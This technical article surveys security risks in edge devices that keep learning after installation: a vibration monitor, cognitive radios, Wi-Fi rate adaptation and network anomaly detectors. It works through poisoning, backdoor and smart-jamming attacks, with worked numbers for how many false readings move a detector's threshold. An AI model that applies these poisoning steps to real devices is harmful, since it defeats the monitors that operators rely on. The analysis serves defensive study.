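# Security risks of networked edge devices that keep learning after deployment

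## What changes when a device keeps learning after it is installed

An edge device is a connected device that senses, computes and acts on the spot, outside any data centre. Examples include phones, radios, security cameras, smart speakers and the sensors on factory machines. Many edge devices behave the same way for years unless somebody installs new software. Others adjust their behaviour to what they sense in use. Anyone who controls part of what such a device senses can influence what it learns, and therefore what it does weeks later, without breaking into it. Researchers first described this problem clearly in 2008, for radios, and have since found versions of it in network monitors, phones and industrial equipment.

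### One monitor, built three ways

A vibration monitor, for example, is a small sensor board that a technician bolts to a fan or motor. It raises an alarm when the shaking suggests that a bearing is about to fail.

In a fixed-function version, the maker writes a limit into the software, say 4 millimetres per second, and the board compares each reading with that limit. The board's behaviour changes only when the maker or owner installs new software. In an inference-only version ("inference" means running a trained model), the maker replaces the limit with a small neural network trained on recordings of healthy machines. The board runs the network but never changes it. A learning version starts with a limit or a model and keeps revising it using its own readings.

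A learning device's learned state is everything it has stored from experience that affects its behaviour. A log of past alarms that only a technician reads is not part of the learned state, but becomes part of it once the device uses the log to make decisions. A device can learn without a neural network, for example by keeping a running average.

### The loop

A learning monitor takes a reading, judges it against its learned state, acts on the result, and then uses the reading to adjust the learned state. The next reading meets a slightly different device. In a very simple design (the numbers here are only an illustration) the board sounds the alarm at twice the average vibration, and after each reading it computes

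new average = 0.99 × old average + 0.01 × latest reading

A healthy fan that vibrates at 2 mm/s gives an alarm level of 4 mm/s. Each new reading has a weight of 1% in the average, and about 37% of that weight remains after 100 more readings. A sensible designer adds a guard that makes the board skip the update whenever a reading sets off the alarm, because otherwise the monitor would learn to treat the vibration of a failing bearing as normal.

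Designs differ in what the update step rewrites:

- an average or a threshold, as here;
- the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that determine its output;
- a store of saved examples, such as a few recordings of the owner's voice against which a speaker compares new ones;
- text notes, which a device with a language model on board may write about its user and read back before it answers;
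- a model that many devices share. In federated learning each device trains locally and a server combines the changes, so one unit's experience reaches the others.

*What changes after deployment?* (2026), a survey of learning on very small devices, draws on work that includes speaker verification, keyword spotting, detecting people in rooms, and pressure sensors that recalibrate themselves.

### Why makers want it

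The monitor example comes from an experiment reported in *TinyOL* (2021). The researchers mounted a sensor board on a fan, recorded the fan's vibration and trained a network to reconstruct the signal, so that a large reconstruction error would indicate something unusual. They then removed the board and put it back as precisely as they could, but the small change in position shifted the errors enough that a fixed threshold produced too many false alarms. They switched on learning over Bluetooth for 2,000 iterations, after which the errors looked much as they had during the original training. Learning added little computing time. They did not leave it on for the life of the device, which matters for security because an attacker can influence what the board learns only while learning is on.

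Sunaga, Kondo and Matsutani (2022), in *Addressing Gap between Training Data and Deployed Environment by On-Device Learning*, tested wireless sensor nodes built around a Raspberry Pi Pico, a very cheap microcontroller. In a noisy environment, nodes that retrained on site detected abnormal vibration in rotating machines more accurately than a model that only made predictions. Retraining on the node also reduced radio traffic and battery use.

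Sites differ, and a single site also changes as bearings wear and seasons turn. Concept drift is a change over time in the data a device receives, which makes an unchanged model less accurate. (*TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any unexpected mismatch between training data and operating data, which would include the refitted fan board.) The obvious remedy is retraining, which need not happen on the device. A maker could collect new recordings, retrain the model in a data centre and ship the result, and would presumably recover much of the same accuracy. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) presents incremental learning on the device as a way to avoid that complete redeployment.

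The case for learning on the device rests largely on the drawbacks of moving data. The textbook chapter *On-Device Learning* cites privacy, since keystrokes and heart rates can stay on the phone or watch that recorded them. It also cites connectivity, because a sensor on a pipeline or in a field may reach a server only rarely or at some expense, yet still has to adjust its thresholds with the seasons. Its other reasons are personalisation and the cost of central servers. These reasons all seem legitimate, and a ban on learning would make devices noticeably less accurate in the places where the fan board failed.

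### Attacks now and attacks later

An attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can affect a system. For the monitor, these include the network connection, the debugging port and the software update channel. The metal housing is also part of the attack surface, because anyone who can shake it can supply input.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It separates a training stage, in which a model learns, from a deployment stage, in which the model makes predictions on new data. Evasion attacks happen during deployment, when an attacker alters an input so that the model decides wrongly, without changing the model. In a poisoning attack, which happens during training, the attacker uses control of some of the training data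 or the model's parameters to change the model's later decisions. The oldest poisoning attack it lists, from 2006, misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms.

Training and deployment happen at the same time on a learning device. The monitor learns from the same readings it evaluates, so one shake of the housing can serve as evasion, poisoning, or both. In a backdoor attack, a model learns to misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears in its input. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and deployment data, and a single sensor supplies both on the monitor.

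Suppose an attacker wants the example monitor to miss a bearing that will soon vibrate at 5 mm/s. The fixed-function board has a limit of 4, so the attacker has to disguise the vibration for as long as it lasts, perhaps by padding the sensor's mount. With the learning board, the attacker can prepare in advance by producing vibrations just under the alarm level. Each of these readings is nearly twice the average, so it raises the average by nearly 1%. The alarm level rises by the same proportion, so the next reading can be slightly higher without triggering the alarm. After 23 such readings, the alarm level has passed 5. If the bearing then fails, the board raises no alarm and treats the faulty vibration as healthy, which moves its average up towards 5 and its alarm level towards 10. The attacker has to time this well, because if they stop after 23 readings while the bearing is still sound,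 a handful of normal readings will bring the alarm level back below 5.

The board counts every fan reading below the alarm level as healthy because no one labels the readings for it, so the attacker did not have to mislabel anything. NIST uses the term "clean-label poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker supplies examples but does not choose their labels.

A different attacker may want to make the monitor useless rather than hide one event. Padding that lets almost no vibration through would halve the average in about 70 readings and lower the alarm level to 2. Once the padding is removed, ordinary running sets off the alarm. The guard blocks updates during an alarm, so the board can't relearn what ordinary running looks like, and the staff will probably disconnect the monitor.

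NIST calls an attack that hides chosen events an integrity violation and one that degrades the whole system an availability breakdown, but the two categories can overlap. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors that watch industrial plants for cyberattacks. Operators often retrain these detectors on operating data because the plant's signals drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining so that the detector later misses the real attack. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as an availability attack, although it hides an event. They also note that availability poisoning usually shows up in standard measures of accuracy. A laboratory can check those measures using labelled test data, but the owner of a board installed on a fan has no such data and learns of the problem from false alarms.

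### Writing to memory and adding to experience

*On-Device Learning* distinguishes two ways to corrupt a learned state. An attacker can tamper with data the device has stored, such as the examples it keeps for retraining, or inject poisoned examples while the device adapts. Tampering requires write access to the device's memory, or a flaw that grants it. An attacker with that access can set the monitor's average to any number in one step. Passwords, encryption and signed software are designed to prevent this.

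An attacker can change what a device learns without permission to write to its memory. The attacker adds false signals to what the device senses, and the device's own software, working as intended, writes the result into memory. Encryption does not prevent this because the false reading enters before the data is encrypted. The attacker does not need to touch the device either. In 2017, researchers used a loudspeaker to produce false readings in motion sensors.

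The worked example shows the limits on an attacker in the weaker position. False readings mix with genuine ones, the update rule caps how far each reading can move the average, and the guard discards the most obvious false ones. How much an attacker can achieve within such limits varies greatly between designs and must be determined by calculation and experiment.

### Risks that every edge device carries

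Few attackers need to be so patient, because someone who knows the factory password can switch the monitor off, whichever version it is. In Help Net Security's *Edge computing's biggest lie*, Piotr Buliński, chief technology officer of the device-management company Qbee, describes "frozen" devices that run old system software nobody can rebuild, and updates that fail on a weak mobile link or during a power cut. He has a commercial interest in the problem, but it is a familiar one. According to The New Indian Express's summary of Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, exploited software flaws had overtaken stolen credentials as the leading cause, at 31% of the incidents reviewed. That figure covers breaches of all kinds, so it is only a rough guide to the risk for edge devices.

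Running a model adds hardware that has its own flaws. In *Speed Kills*, Danduri and Machiry (2026) studied AI accelerators, the specialised chips that let a small device run neural networks quickly. These chips work outside the restrictions that an operating system places on applications, and they have little information about which memory belongs to the system and which to an application. A malicious application can therefore get the chip to carry out privileged operations on its behalf, which security researchers call a confused deputy attack. Danduri and Machiry examined seven accelerators, from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip, and found the attack feasible on six. They estimate that it affects more than 128 chip designs and more than 100 million devices. Their proposed defence, which validates requests on demand, slowed the system by about 15% in a simulator.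 The attack requires a malicious application already on the device, so it should be a greater concern for phones than for sealed monitors that run a single program.

A model that does not learn after installation is also open to evasion and theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works from 2019 to 2025 and deliberately left out training on the device. Roughly a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial attacks, which include evasion, but the review found no defence papers on them. Half of the defence papers dealt with theft of intellectual property, the subject of only about a quarter of the attack papers. The lack of defences against evasion is specific to research on edge devices. NIST lists several general defences, such as training a model on deceptive inputs with their correct labels, but they reduce accuracy or require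 extra computing time, which is scarce on a microcontroller.

### What learning adds

| | Fixed-function | Inference-only | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides an alarm | A limit in the maker's software | A model that the maker trained beforehand | A limit or model that the board keeps revising |
| Effect of a false reading | A wrong decision now | A wrong decision now | A wrong decision now, and possibly later ones |
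| Routes to a lasting change | Alter the software | Alter the software or the model | Alter either, or feed the sensor |
| A thousand units after a year | The same limit | The same model | A different learned state on each |

The main difference is in the second row. The first two boards don't keep a false reading after it does its damage. The learning board stores it, so the attacker can be far away when the reading takes effect.

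The update process is a new target. A device that only runs inference can keep its model in read-only memory or compare it with the maker's copy at each startup. Neither method can protect learned state, which has to stay writable and is expected to change. An intruder who gets in through an ordinary flaw can therefore edit that state in a way that resembles normal learning. An attacker who could provoke constant updates might also drain the device's power without teaching it anything in particular. *On-Device Learning* puts one pass of training on a microcontroller at several millijoules, an appreciable share of the energy available to a sensor that runs on harvested power.

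Units that keep learning come to differ from one another. This gives the defender some protection, because an attacker who buys a monitor and takes it apart does not learn the alarm level of every other monitor. The protection is partial, since Vassilev and colleagues report that evasion inputs built against one model often work on another. For whoever maintains the fleet, the variety is mostly a burden. The maker has seen neither the readings that shaped a given board nor the sequence of its updates. Attestation, a device's cryptographically signed report of the software or data it holds, can confirm that the board runs the right program, but the maker has no reference copy of the right average for that particular fan. Buliński recommends comparing each device with its peers or its own history and investigating outliers. But uncompromised learning monitors also drift away from their peers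 and their own past, because each one adapts to the machine it monitors.

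## 2008: radios that an attacker could teach

Radio engineers encountered this problem early, because anyone nearby with a transmitter can add to what a radio receives. They were planning cognitive radios, which sense the frequencies around them and adjust their transmissions. Regulators license most frequency bands to particular users, such as television stations, and much of that spectrum is unused at any given time and place. A cognitive radio would find an unused channel, transmit on it, and stop when the licensed user returned.

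Clancy and Goergen (2008), in *Security in Cognitive Radio Networks*, argued that a radio that learns from its surroundings will also learn from an attacker who controls part of them. Their paper offers arguments, scenarios and a few inequalities, but no experiments or simulations, and many of the radios it describes had not yet been built. Burbank (2008) noted that IEEE 802.22, the first large standard in the field, focused on moving between unused television channels, which some engineers would not have called cognitive.

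### Policy radios and learning radios

Clancy and Goergen describe a radio in which software controls every setting, including frequency, power, encryption, and modulation (the way a signal encodes bits). Sensors report readings such as the energy on a channel or the share of corrupted data. A policy radio chooses its settings by applying fixed rules to the current readings. A learning radio can start with no rules. It tries various settings, records how well each one worked, and uses that record to make later choices. The record is its learned state, which Clancy and Goergen call the radio's beliefs.

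Suppose an attacker transmits noise whenever a radio switches to a fast modulation. A policy radio falls back to a slow one until the jamming stops, when its rules switch it back. A learning radio may record that fast modulation gives poor results and keep using the slow one after the attacker has left. That record is hard to correct, because a radio that avoids fast modulation takes no new measurements of it.

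An attacker can clear a channel of cognitive radios, and have it to himself, by transmitting something that resembles a television signal. The radios come back when he stops. The effect can last longer on designs that also record when the licensed user transmits in order to predict the gaps. If the licensed user transmits in regular time slots, an attacker can make the pattern look random by adding fake transmissions at odd moments while the radio is learning. The radio then cannot predict the gaps and transmits little or nothing, even after the fake transmissions have stopped.

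Encryption is no more help here than it was for the vibration monitor, because noise carries no signature that a radio could check.

### The attack on the scoring rule

A learning radio needs some way to decide which settings worked best. Clancy and Goergen give it a score with three parts:

f = w1P + w2R + w3S

P is a score for low power use, R is the data rate, S is the level of security, and the weights w1, w2 and w3 set how much each one counts. The radio fixes its own power and encryption, so an outsider can affect only R. The attacker wants the radio to settle on a weaker security level s1 instead of a stronger level s2. He jams the channel whenever the radio tries s2, which lowers the data rate from r2 to r1, and leaves the channel alone whenever it tries s1. The radio will prefer s1 if

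w1P + w2r2 + w3s1 > w1P + w2r1 + w3s2

The power term is the same on both sides and drops out, which leaves

r1 < r2 − (w3/w2)(s2 − s1)

For example, let w2 = 2, w3 = 1, s1 = 1, s2 = 3 and r2 = 10. The limit is then 10 − ½ × 2 = 9, so any jammed rate below 9 is enough.

| What the radio tries | Data rate | Score, leaving out power |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger security, clear channel | 10 | 2 × 10 + 3 = 23 |
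| Weaker security, clear channel | 10 | 2 × 10 + 1 = 21 |
| Stronger security, jammed channel | 8.5 | 2 × 8.5 + 3 = 20 |

The attacker only has to slow the radio by a little over a tenth, and only while it is trying stronger encryption. Afterwards the radio runs at full speed with weak encryption. Clancy and Goergen point out that the trick already works on people, since an engineer whose wireless link fails every time he turns encryption on may blame the encryption and leave it off.

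The attack's success depends on the weights. With w3 = 5, the jammed rate has to fall below 5, and with w3 = 10 the limit is zero, so no amount of jamming will make the radio abandon the stronger setting. But a radio with w3 = 10 would give up its entire data rate to keep that setting. A designer who values encryption that highly would do better to make it a rule instead of part of the score.

The attack also fails against radios that learn offline, which observe the channel once and then calculate the best settings. Such a radio never transmits with s2 during the search, so the attacker cannot jam s2 selectively to make it look worse than s1. Jamming during the one observation would lower the predicted rate for both settings alike, and s2 would still score two points higher. Clancy and Goergen therefore call these radios immune, on the assumption that what the radio observes does not depend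 on its settings. They also concede that such a radio hardly needs a learning engine, since its behaviour reduces to that of a policy radio.

That immunity does not extend to other attacks. Salmi and Bogucka (2026) studied a backdoor in a neural network that identifies an incoming signal's modulation. Their attacker physically alters signals before transmission, using tools that explain a network's decisions to choose where to put the trigger. A model can pick up such a backdoor from its training signals even if it never learns in service.

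### A test on Wi-Fi cards

Experiments with ordinary Wi-Fi cards tested the idea on real hardware. A card of that period could send at speeds from 1 to 54 megabits per second (Mbps), and it chose a speed based on its record of which packets had got through. That record is a very small learned state. *A Measurement-Driven Anti-Jamming System for 802.11 Networks* (Pelechrinis, Broustis and colleagues, 2011) reports indoor experiments in which popular methods of choosing the speed made performance worse under jamming.

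Noubir, Rajaraman and colleagues (2011), in *On the Robustness of IEEE802.11 Rate Adaptation Algorithms against Smart Jamming*, built a jammer that came close to Clancy and Goergen's example. Every Wi-Fi packet announces its own speed in an unencrypted header. The jammer read the header and destroyed fast packets while letting slow ones through. The researchers tried it on four methods:

- SampleRate keeps an average transmission time for each speed and uses the quickest. After every ten packets it tries another speed. It sets aside any speed with more than three failures in a row, and considers it again after two seconds.
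- ONOE steps down after one bad second. To step up it needs either a second without a single failure or ten more good seconds than bad ones.
- AMRR steps down after two failures in a row and up after ten successes in a row.
- The fourth was the method in a Windows XP driver, whose code the researchers could not see.

Once the jammer had driven a link down to 1 Mbps, it could keep the link there by destroying about eight packets a second against SampleRate, six against AMRR and five against ONOE. After the jamming stopped, link speeds recovered much more slowly than they had fallen. The researchers could not hold the Windows driver at 1 Mbps, which tried 2 Mbps again after each success at 1 Mbps, however often 2 Mbps had failed.

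Noubir and colleagues connected the radios by cable, and they had to slow the Wi-Fi signal to a quarter of its normal bandwidth because the jammer took about two milliseconds to react. They argue that neither change affects how the cards choose a speed, which seems right. More importantly, the harm on this single link was temporary. Clancy and Goergen wrote that a learning radio "might permanently associate" fast modulation with poor results, but these cards kept retrying the speeds they had abandoned. How long a false lesson lasts depends heavily on how often the device retries what it has abandoned.

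Predictability was the other weakness. An attacker who knows that SampleRate experiments after every ten packets can jam only the experiments. *Jamming-Resistant Rate Adaptation* (2014), a Boston University paper, proved that a jammer can defeat SampleRate and another common method by hitting 10% of packets or fewer. It then added randomness to the second method, and in simulation the jammer had to hit about 33% of packets. The attack is still possible, but it takes at least three times as much jamming.

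### A radio that jams for the attacker

Clancy and Goergen's most striking scenario turns the victim against somebody else. A cognitive radio shares a channel with a licensed user and scores its behaviour by

f = w1T − w2I

where T is the useful data it delivers and I is the interference it causes. It ought to learn to transmit only when the licensed user is silent. The attacker jams exactly those silent periods, with a signal that the radio's sensors miss. The radio finds that it gets data through only while the licensed user is transmitting, so it learns to transmit then, and becomes a jammer itself.

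Many radios spread their data over narrow subcarriers and reserve a few of these, the pilot tones, as references for the receiver. An attacker can stop the receiver from locking on by sending a plain steady wave on the pilot tones, and the radio's sensors are unlikely to register that wave as another user.

The scenario also requires w1T to be larger than w2I while the licensed user is transmitting, because a radio that stays silent scores zero and will transmit only if it can score more. If the designer has weighted interference heavily enough, the radio stops transmitting at those times. The attacker has then disabled the radio but has not made it interfere with the licensed user.

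A firm rule against transmitting over licensed users removes the problem because the radio has nothing to trade off. The 802.22 standard takes roughly that approach. Burbank showed that an attacker can exploit the rule in a different way. The attacker can imitate a television signal, raise its power until the network changes channels, and then follow the network from channel to channel at that power level. This takes much less power than overpowering the network's signals. The attack doesn't depend on the network learning anything, so the harm ends when the attacker stops.

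### Can a false lesson spread?

Clancy and Goergen also imagined learned behaviour that passes from radio to radio. If a radio in state S transmits in a way that puts its neighbour into state S, the neighbour then does the same to the next radio, and eventually every radio in the area is in state S. They called this a cognitive radio virus and wrote that it could spread between "non-cooperative" radios, which never exchange messages. They thought it plausible because radios that share a channel fairly tend to go through the same steps, so an attacker who shifts the common pattern might shift it for all of them.

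In the paper's next section, they write that an attack on one radio in a non-cooperative network will not affect any others, because each radio takes its own measurements and makes its own decisions. The two views are hard to reconcile as stated. The second holds for an attack that changes what one radio has recorded but not much of what it transmits, since its neighbours then have little new to sense. But each radio's transmissions are part of what the others measure, so a false lesson that changes how one radio transmits can affect its neighbours even if they receive no messages from it.

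Noubir and colleagues jammed one link in a small Wi-Fi network and left the others alone. The victim's throughput fell from 16.1 to 1.02 Mbps, and the average on the other links fell from 15.4 to 0.96 Mbps. Wi-Fi gives every station an equal number of turns, and a slow station takes far longer over each turn, so the others have to wait. This refutes the claim that neighbours are safe, but it does not show false learning spreading between stations like a virus. The neighbours' own speed setting stayed at 54 Mbps throughout, so they had learned nothing false and slowed only because they were waiting for their turns.

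The same researchers' analysis of ONOE suggests an effect closer to a virus, in which stations could hold one another at the lowest speed after the jamming stops. On a busy network, stations' packets collide, and ONOE cannot distinguish a collision from a poor link. With three or more stations competing, the calculated chance that ONOE ever returns to a higher speed is below 0.1%. The evidence for this collapse is mostly mathematical, because the tests of the smart jammer used a single link.

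Nobody in this field seems to have produced a learned behaviour that fully reproduces itself in other radios, and Clancy and Goergen's malicious example would not do so. A radio that has learned to transmit at the same time as the licensed user leaves that user's silent periods free. Neighbouring radios would find those periods clearer than before and learn to use them, which is the correct behaviour.

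When radios exchange information, an attacker may need to fool only one of them. Clancy and Goergen describe a cautious 802.22 network in which one device's report of a television signal makes every device change channel. Burbank compared the spread of false behaviour through cooperating radios to a computer worm, and was more specific than Clancy and Goergen about what the attacker needs. To shape what a radio learns, an attacker must have some insight into its learning method and goals, keep up the false signals for a long time, and watch the results so that he can adjust. Because these requirements are demanding, Burbank concluded that designers should keep the goals and methods secret. The Wi-Fi experiments suggest that secrecy gives a mass-produced device limited protection, since three of the four methods were in a driver whose code anyone could read.

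### Learning to recognise transmitters

A radio can also learn to tell different kinds of signal apart without labelled examples. In *Security threats to signal classifiers using self-organizing maps*, Clancy and Khawar (2009) simulated an attack on a radio that does this with a self-organising map, a neural network that holds a grid of typical signals. Each new signal pulls the nearest typical signal, and its neighbours on the grid, slightly towards itself, and in time different regions of the grid come to represent different kinds of transmitter. By manipulating their signals for a while, the attackers shifted the boundaries between regions until the radio classed the attackers as licensed users, and other radios then left the spectrum to them.

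Clancy and Khawar describe the misclassification as permanent. An attacker who simply imitates a licensed user has to keep doing so for as long as he wants the channel, whereas here he can stop once the map has shifted. If the map keeps adapting, his ordinary transmissions might reinforce the error, because the radio would classify them as coming from a licensed user.

The choice of algorithm affects how well a radio resists attack. *Spectrum Sensing Security in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2010), a University of Maryland thesis, simulated three attacks on several methods of sorting signals. All three did damage, but K-means, which groups signals around a set number of averages, and a weighted method resisted them better than the rest.

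Both 2008 papers expressed hope that radios might recognise individual transmitters by their fingerprints, the small quirks that manufacturing leaves in every signal. Clancy and Goergen warned that an attacker might forge one. Another problem is that a system has to store examples of the fingerprints and may update them. *SATversary* (2025) reports poisoning attacks on a system that fingerprints satellites. The attacks gradually shift the stored examples until the system accepts the attacker's transmitter. They worked best when the attacker did not need the system to keep accepting the real satellite, though an operator would presumably notice if it stopped. Getting the system to accept both transmitters was much harder, and failed when the system required a close match.

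The most recent attacks are on radios that use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. This is a modern form of Clancy and Goergen's scoring rule. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), the attacker waits until the program is doing well and then shrinks its reward or reverses the sign, so that it learns to avoid good actions. In *When Critics Disagree* (2026), the attacker times the interference by the program's uncertainty, striking when its two running estimates of how good each action is differ most. This caused larger and longer-lasting losses than striking at regular intervals, which suggests that tests with poorly timed attacks will make a learning radio look safer than it is.

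Neither attack, however, is good evidence of what an outsider with only a transmitter could do. Both assume that the attacker can change the reward itself, which is closer to writing in the device's memory than to feeding its sensors. A jammer could shrink a reward that depends on data rate, but could not make the data rate negative. The attacker would also need to know or estimate values inside the victim's program.

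Learning may also help the defender. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Access in Cognitive IoT Networks* (2025) describes a jammer that learns from the network which channels to attack, and proposes a radio that also learns as the defence. A radio with fixed rules would be easy for such a jammer to predict, so giving up learning carries its own security risk.

### The proposed remedies

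Clancy and Goergen suggested five defences. They tested none of them, but the later experiments allow some judgement.

They wanted designers to treat every sensor reading as possibly false, and to work out how often each sensor will be wrong both in ordinary use and under attack. If the attacker's power is limited, designers can calculate the most he could achieve. This approach is sensible but limited, because a receiver generally cannot tell jamming from an accidental collision. Noubir and colleagues list that as one of the main weaknesses of Wi-Fi.

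Another proposal was "common sense": the radio should reject lessons that contradict known principles. Clancy and Goergen themselves recognised that this could make it reject true lessons. For example, a radio might reject the lesson that a wider channel carries less data because it contradicts information theory, even though the lesson could be true where the wider channel overlaps with a neighbour's signal. Such checks probably work better for rules about what the radio may do, such as staying off a licensed user's channel, than for facts about the world.

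Radios are harder to fool individually when they share what they have learned. Clancy and Goergen proposed taking a weighted average of what all the radios in a network had learned, but warned that an attacker with influence over a few of them might then sway the whole group (a problem that returned with federated learning). Burbank suggested that radios build up trust in one another over time, and that some of them act as diagnosticians for the rest. He added that if radios lost trust too easily, an attacker could provoke the network into cutting off honest ones. *Security and Privacy Challenges in Cognitive Wireless Sensor Networks* (Sen, 2013) extended these concerns to networks of small sensors, which often run unattended and have little power to spare for such checks.

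Letting devices learn only in controlled surroundings, with an outside audit to rule out hostile signals, would stop most of these attacks. It would also remove most of the benefit of learning for devices like the refitted fan board, which had to learn where it was installed.

Expiry is probably the most useful of the five. Clancy and Goergen wanted radios to keep recomputing what they had learned with a moving average, so that old lessons fade. A moving average is not enough against the scoring attack, because the radio's record of s2 cannot improve until the radio tries s2 again. The radio also has to retry rejected settings from time to time. The Windows driver did this constantly, which is why the jammer could not keep it stuck on a poor setting. SampleRate did it on a schedule, and a jammer who stayed nearby could spoil each attempt by sending eight packets a second. Expiry therefore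 works well against an attacker who leaves but poorly against one who stays. It also makes the device forget true lessons along with false ones.

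## From 2009: how far false traffic can move a network detector

Letting a device forget what it learned earlier makes it easier to correct, but also easier to mislead. Researchers have calculated how much easier forgetting makes it to mislead an anomaly detector, which is a much simpler learner than a radio. The detector learns what ordinary network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything unusual. Because ordinary traffic changes, the detector has to keep learning from traffic that nobody has checked, and an attacker may have sent some of it.

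### A detector that keeps an average

The simplest such detector turns each item of traffic, such as a request to a web server, into a list of numbers, which it treats as a point in a many-dimensional space. It stores the mean of past points, called the centre or centroid, and a radius r. It treats a new point within r of the centre as normal and raises an alarm at anything further away. Kloft and Laskov (2012) worked out how far an attacker can move the centre in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, a journal paper that extends their 2010 work. They note that engineers have used the method on network traffic, in wireless sensor networks and on jet engine vibration.

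The detector learns only from points it accepts, which is the same guard the vibration monitor had. If it remembers everything, and began with n clean points, then the i-th new point x moves the centre c by this rule:

new c = c + (x − c) / (n + i)

With a fixed window of n points, each new point replaces an old one:

new c = c + (x − old x) / n

The old point may be the oldest, one chosen at random, or the one nearest to the new point. A very small device can avoid storing any points by removing the mean instead, so that c replaces "old x". The vibration monitor used this rule with n = 100.

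The monitor's alarm level rose in proportion to its average, whereas Kloft and Laskov keep the radius r fixed. They point out that an attacker could also poison a learned radius. If the monitor had used a fixed margin of 2 mm/s above the average, the attacker would have needed 50 readings instead of 23.

### Dragging the centre

Suppose an attacker wants to send an item A that lies outside the normal region. He can't change the stored data, but he can send traffic. His best choice is a point at the edge of the normal region, on the straight line from the centre to A. The detector accepts it, the centre moves slightly towards A, and the whole region moves with it. He places the next point at the new edge and continues until A falls inside the region. Kloft and Laskov assume that he knows the algorithm and its current state. This assumption is cautious but plausible, since someone who can watch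 the same traffic can estimate the same mean.

The displacement D measures the attacker's progress. It is the distance the centre has moved towards A, divided by the radius r. If the target is six radii from the original centre, D must reach 5, because the detector's boundary is already one radius out.

Nelson and Joseph showed in 2006 that a detector that remembers everything is very hard to move far. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, gave the bound in the same year, and Kloft and Laskov proved it again by another route:

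i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

Here i is the number of attack points and e is about 2.718. The cost grows exponentially because the attacker's own points stay in the mean and weigh it down, so each step is shorter than the last. With a fixed window, when the detector removes the mean, every step has the same length, r/n, and the result is simply

D = i/n

For n = 1,000 the two rules compare as follows.

| Displacement, in radii | Points needed if the detector remembers everything | Points needed with a fixed window |
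|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | about 197 | 180 |
| 1 | about 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 2 | about 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 5 | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

The fixed window cuts the attacker's work by a factor of nearly 30 over a distance of five radii. It makes almost no difference over a fifth of a radius, which matters for real attacks.

Choosing a different point to remove doesn't help much. Removing a random point gives the same result on average, and removing the oldest gives a similar one. Removing the nearest neighbour keeps the stored points varied, but in Kloft and Laskov's simulations the attack still advanced at a steady rate, and with high-dimensional data it advanced faster than against the plain mean.

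### What a long memory costs

A detector that remembers everything resists attack because it resists all change. Suppose it has stored a million points and ordinary traffic then shifts for good, say because the owner installs new equipment. The centre needs another million points to cover half the distance. A detector with a window of 1,000 that removes the mean covers about 63% of the distance in 1,000 points, whether the new traffic is real or false. (If the shift takes ordinary traffic outside the radius, neither detector learns from it at all.)

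Shortening the window to 100 lets the detector follow real change ten times as fast, but an attacker then needs only 500 points to move it five radii. Lengthening the window to 10,000 raises that number to 50,000 and slows adaptation to real change in proportion. No value of n avoids this trade-off, because the update rule treats real and false traffic the same way. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise and regard the detector as insecure if the attacker supplies all the data.

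### An attacker who supplies part of the data

Usually he doesn't supply all of it. Let ν (the Greek letter nu) be the fraction of incoming points that come from the attacker. Each of his points pushes the centre forward by one step of r/n. Each ordinary point pulls it back, on average, by D such steps, because ordinary points are still scattered around the original centre. The push and the pull cancel when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected displacement can never exceed

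D = ν / (1 − ν)

If the attacker supplies 5% of the data (ν = 0.05), the limit on how far he can move the centre is about 0.053 radii, however long he persists. If his target lies further outside the boundary than that, he should expect to fail. (The inequality printed after this result in the paper is reversed.) To move the centre five radii, he would have to supply five-sixths of the data.

The window length n affects how quickly the centre approaches the limit, but not the limit itself. With n = 1,000 and ν = 0.05, the expected displacement reaches half the limit after about 730 points, of which the attacker sends about 36. By the same reasoning, a detector that keeps every point has the same limit but takes longer to get near it. A longer memory therefore slows an attacker who maintains a steady share of the traffic, but does not reduce the eventual displacement.

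The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- the detector starts from clean data, and its radius never changes;
- ordinary points arrive independently from one unchanging distribution, centred on the original mean and lying within the original radius;
- the detector accepts every ordinary point, even after the centre has moved.

The limit also applies to the average outcome, so a single run can exceed it, though the variation becomes negligible over a long run with a large window.

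The last assumption in the list is the most doubtful. Once the centre has moved, some ordinary traffic falls outside the radius. The detector rejects it and doesn't learn from it, so that traffic no longer pulls the centre back, and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit α on the false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary points that the detector rejects. If the rate passes α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state. Assuming also that ordinary data are symmetrical about the original centre along the line of attack, the expected displacement stays below

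(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν = 0.05 and α = 0.005, this comes to about 0.058. The looser, more realistic assumption leaves the defender only slightly worse off, provided that somebody can measure the false-alarm rate.

That is a lot to require of an unattended device. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, and learning from it only once there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate. In their experiments they measured false alarms on a separate set of requests known to be harmless, and the owner of a fan board would not have such a set. Real change also produces false alarms, so the protection may stop the detector from learning when the traffic has shifted and it most needs to learn.

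### Tests on web requests

Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 web requests over ten days at a Fraunhofer research institute in Berlin and used 2,950 of them in their experiments. They took 69 attacks, based on 20 known exploits, from Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

The exploits lay very close to normal traffic, only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary. At these distances the exponential bound offers almost no protection, as the top row of the table shows. An attacker with full control could get an exploit accepted by replacing 2% to 35% of a 250-point window, even though the detector used the nearest-neighbour rule and the researchers could only approximate the ideal attack points with valid web requests.

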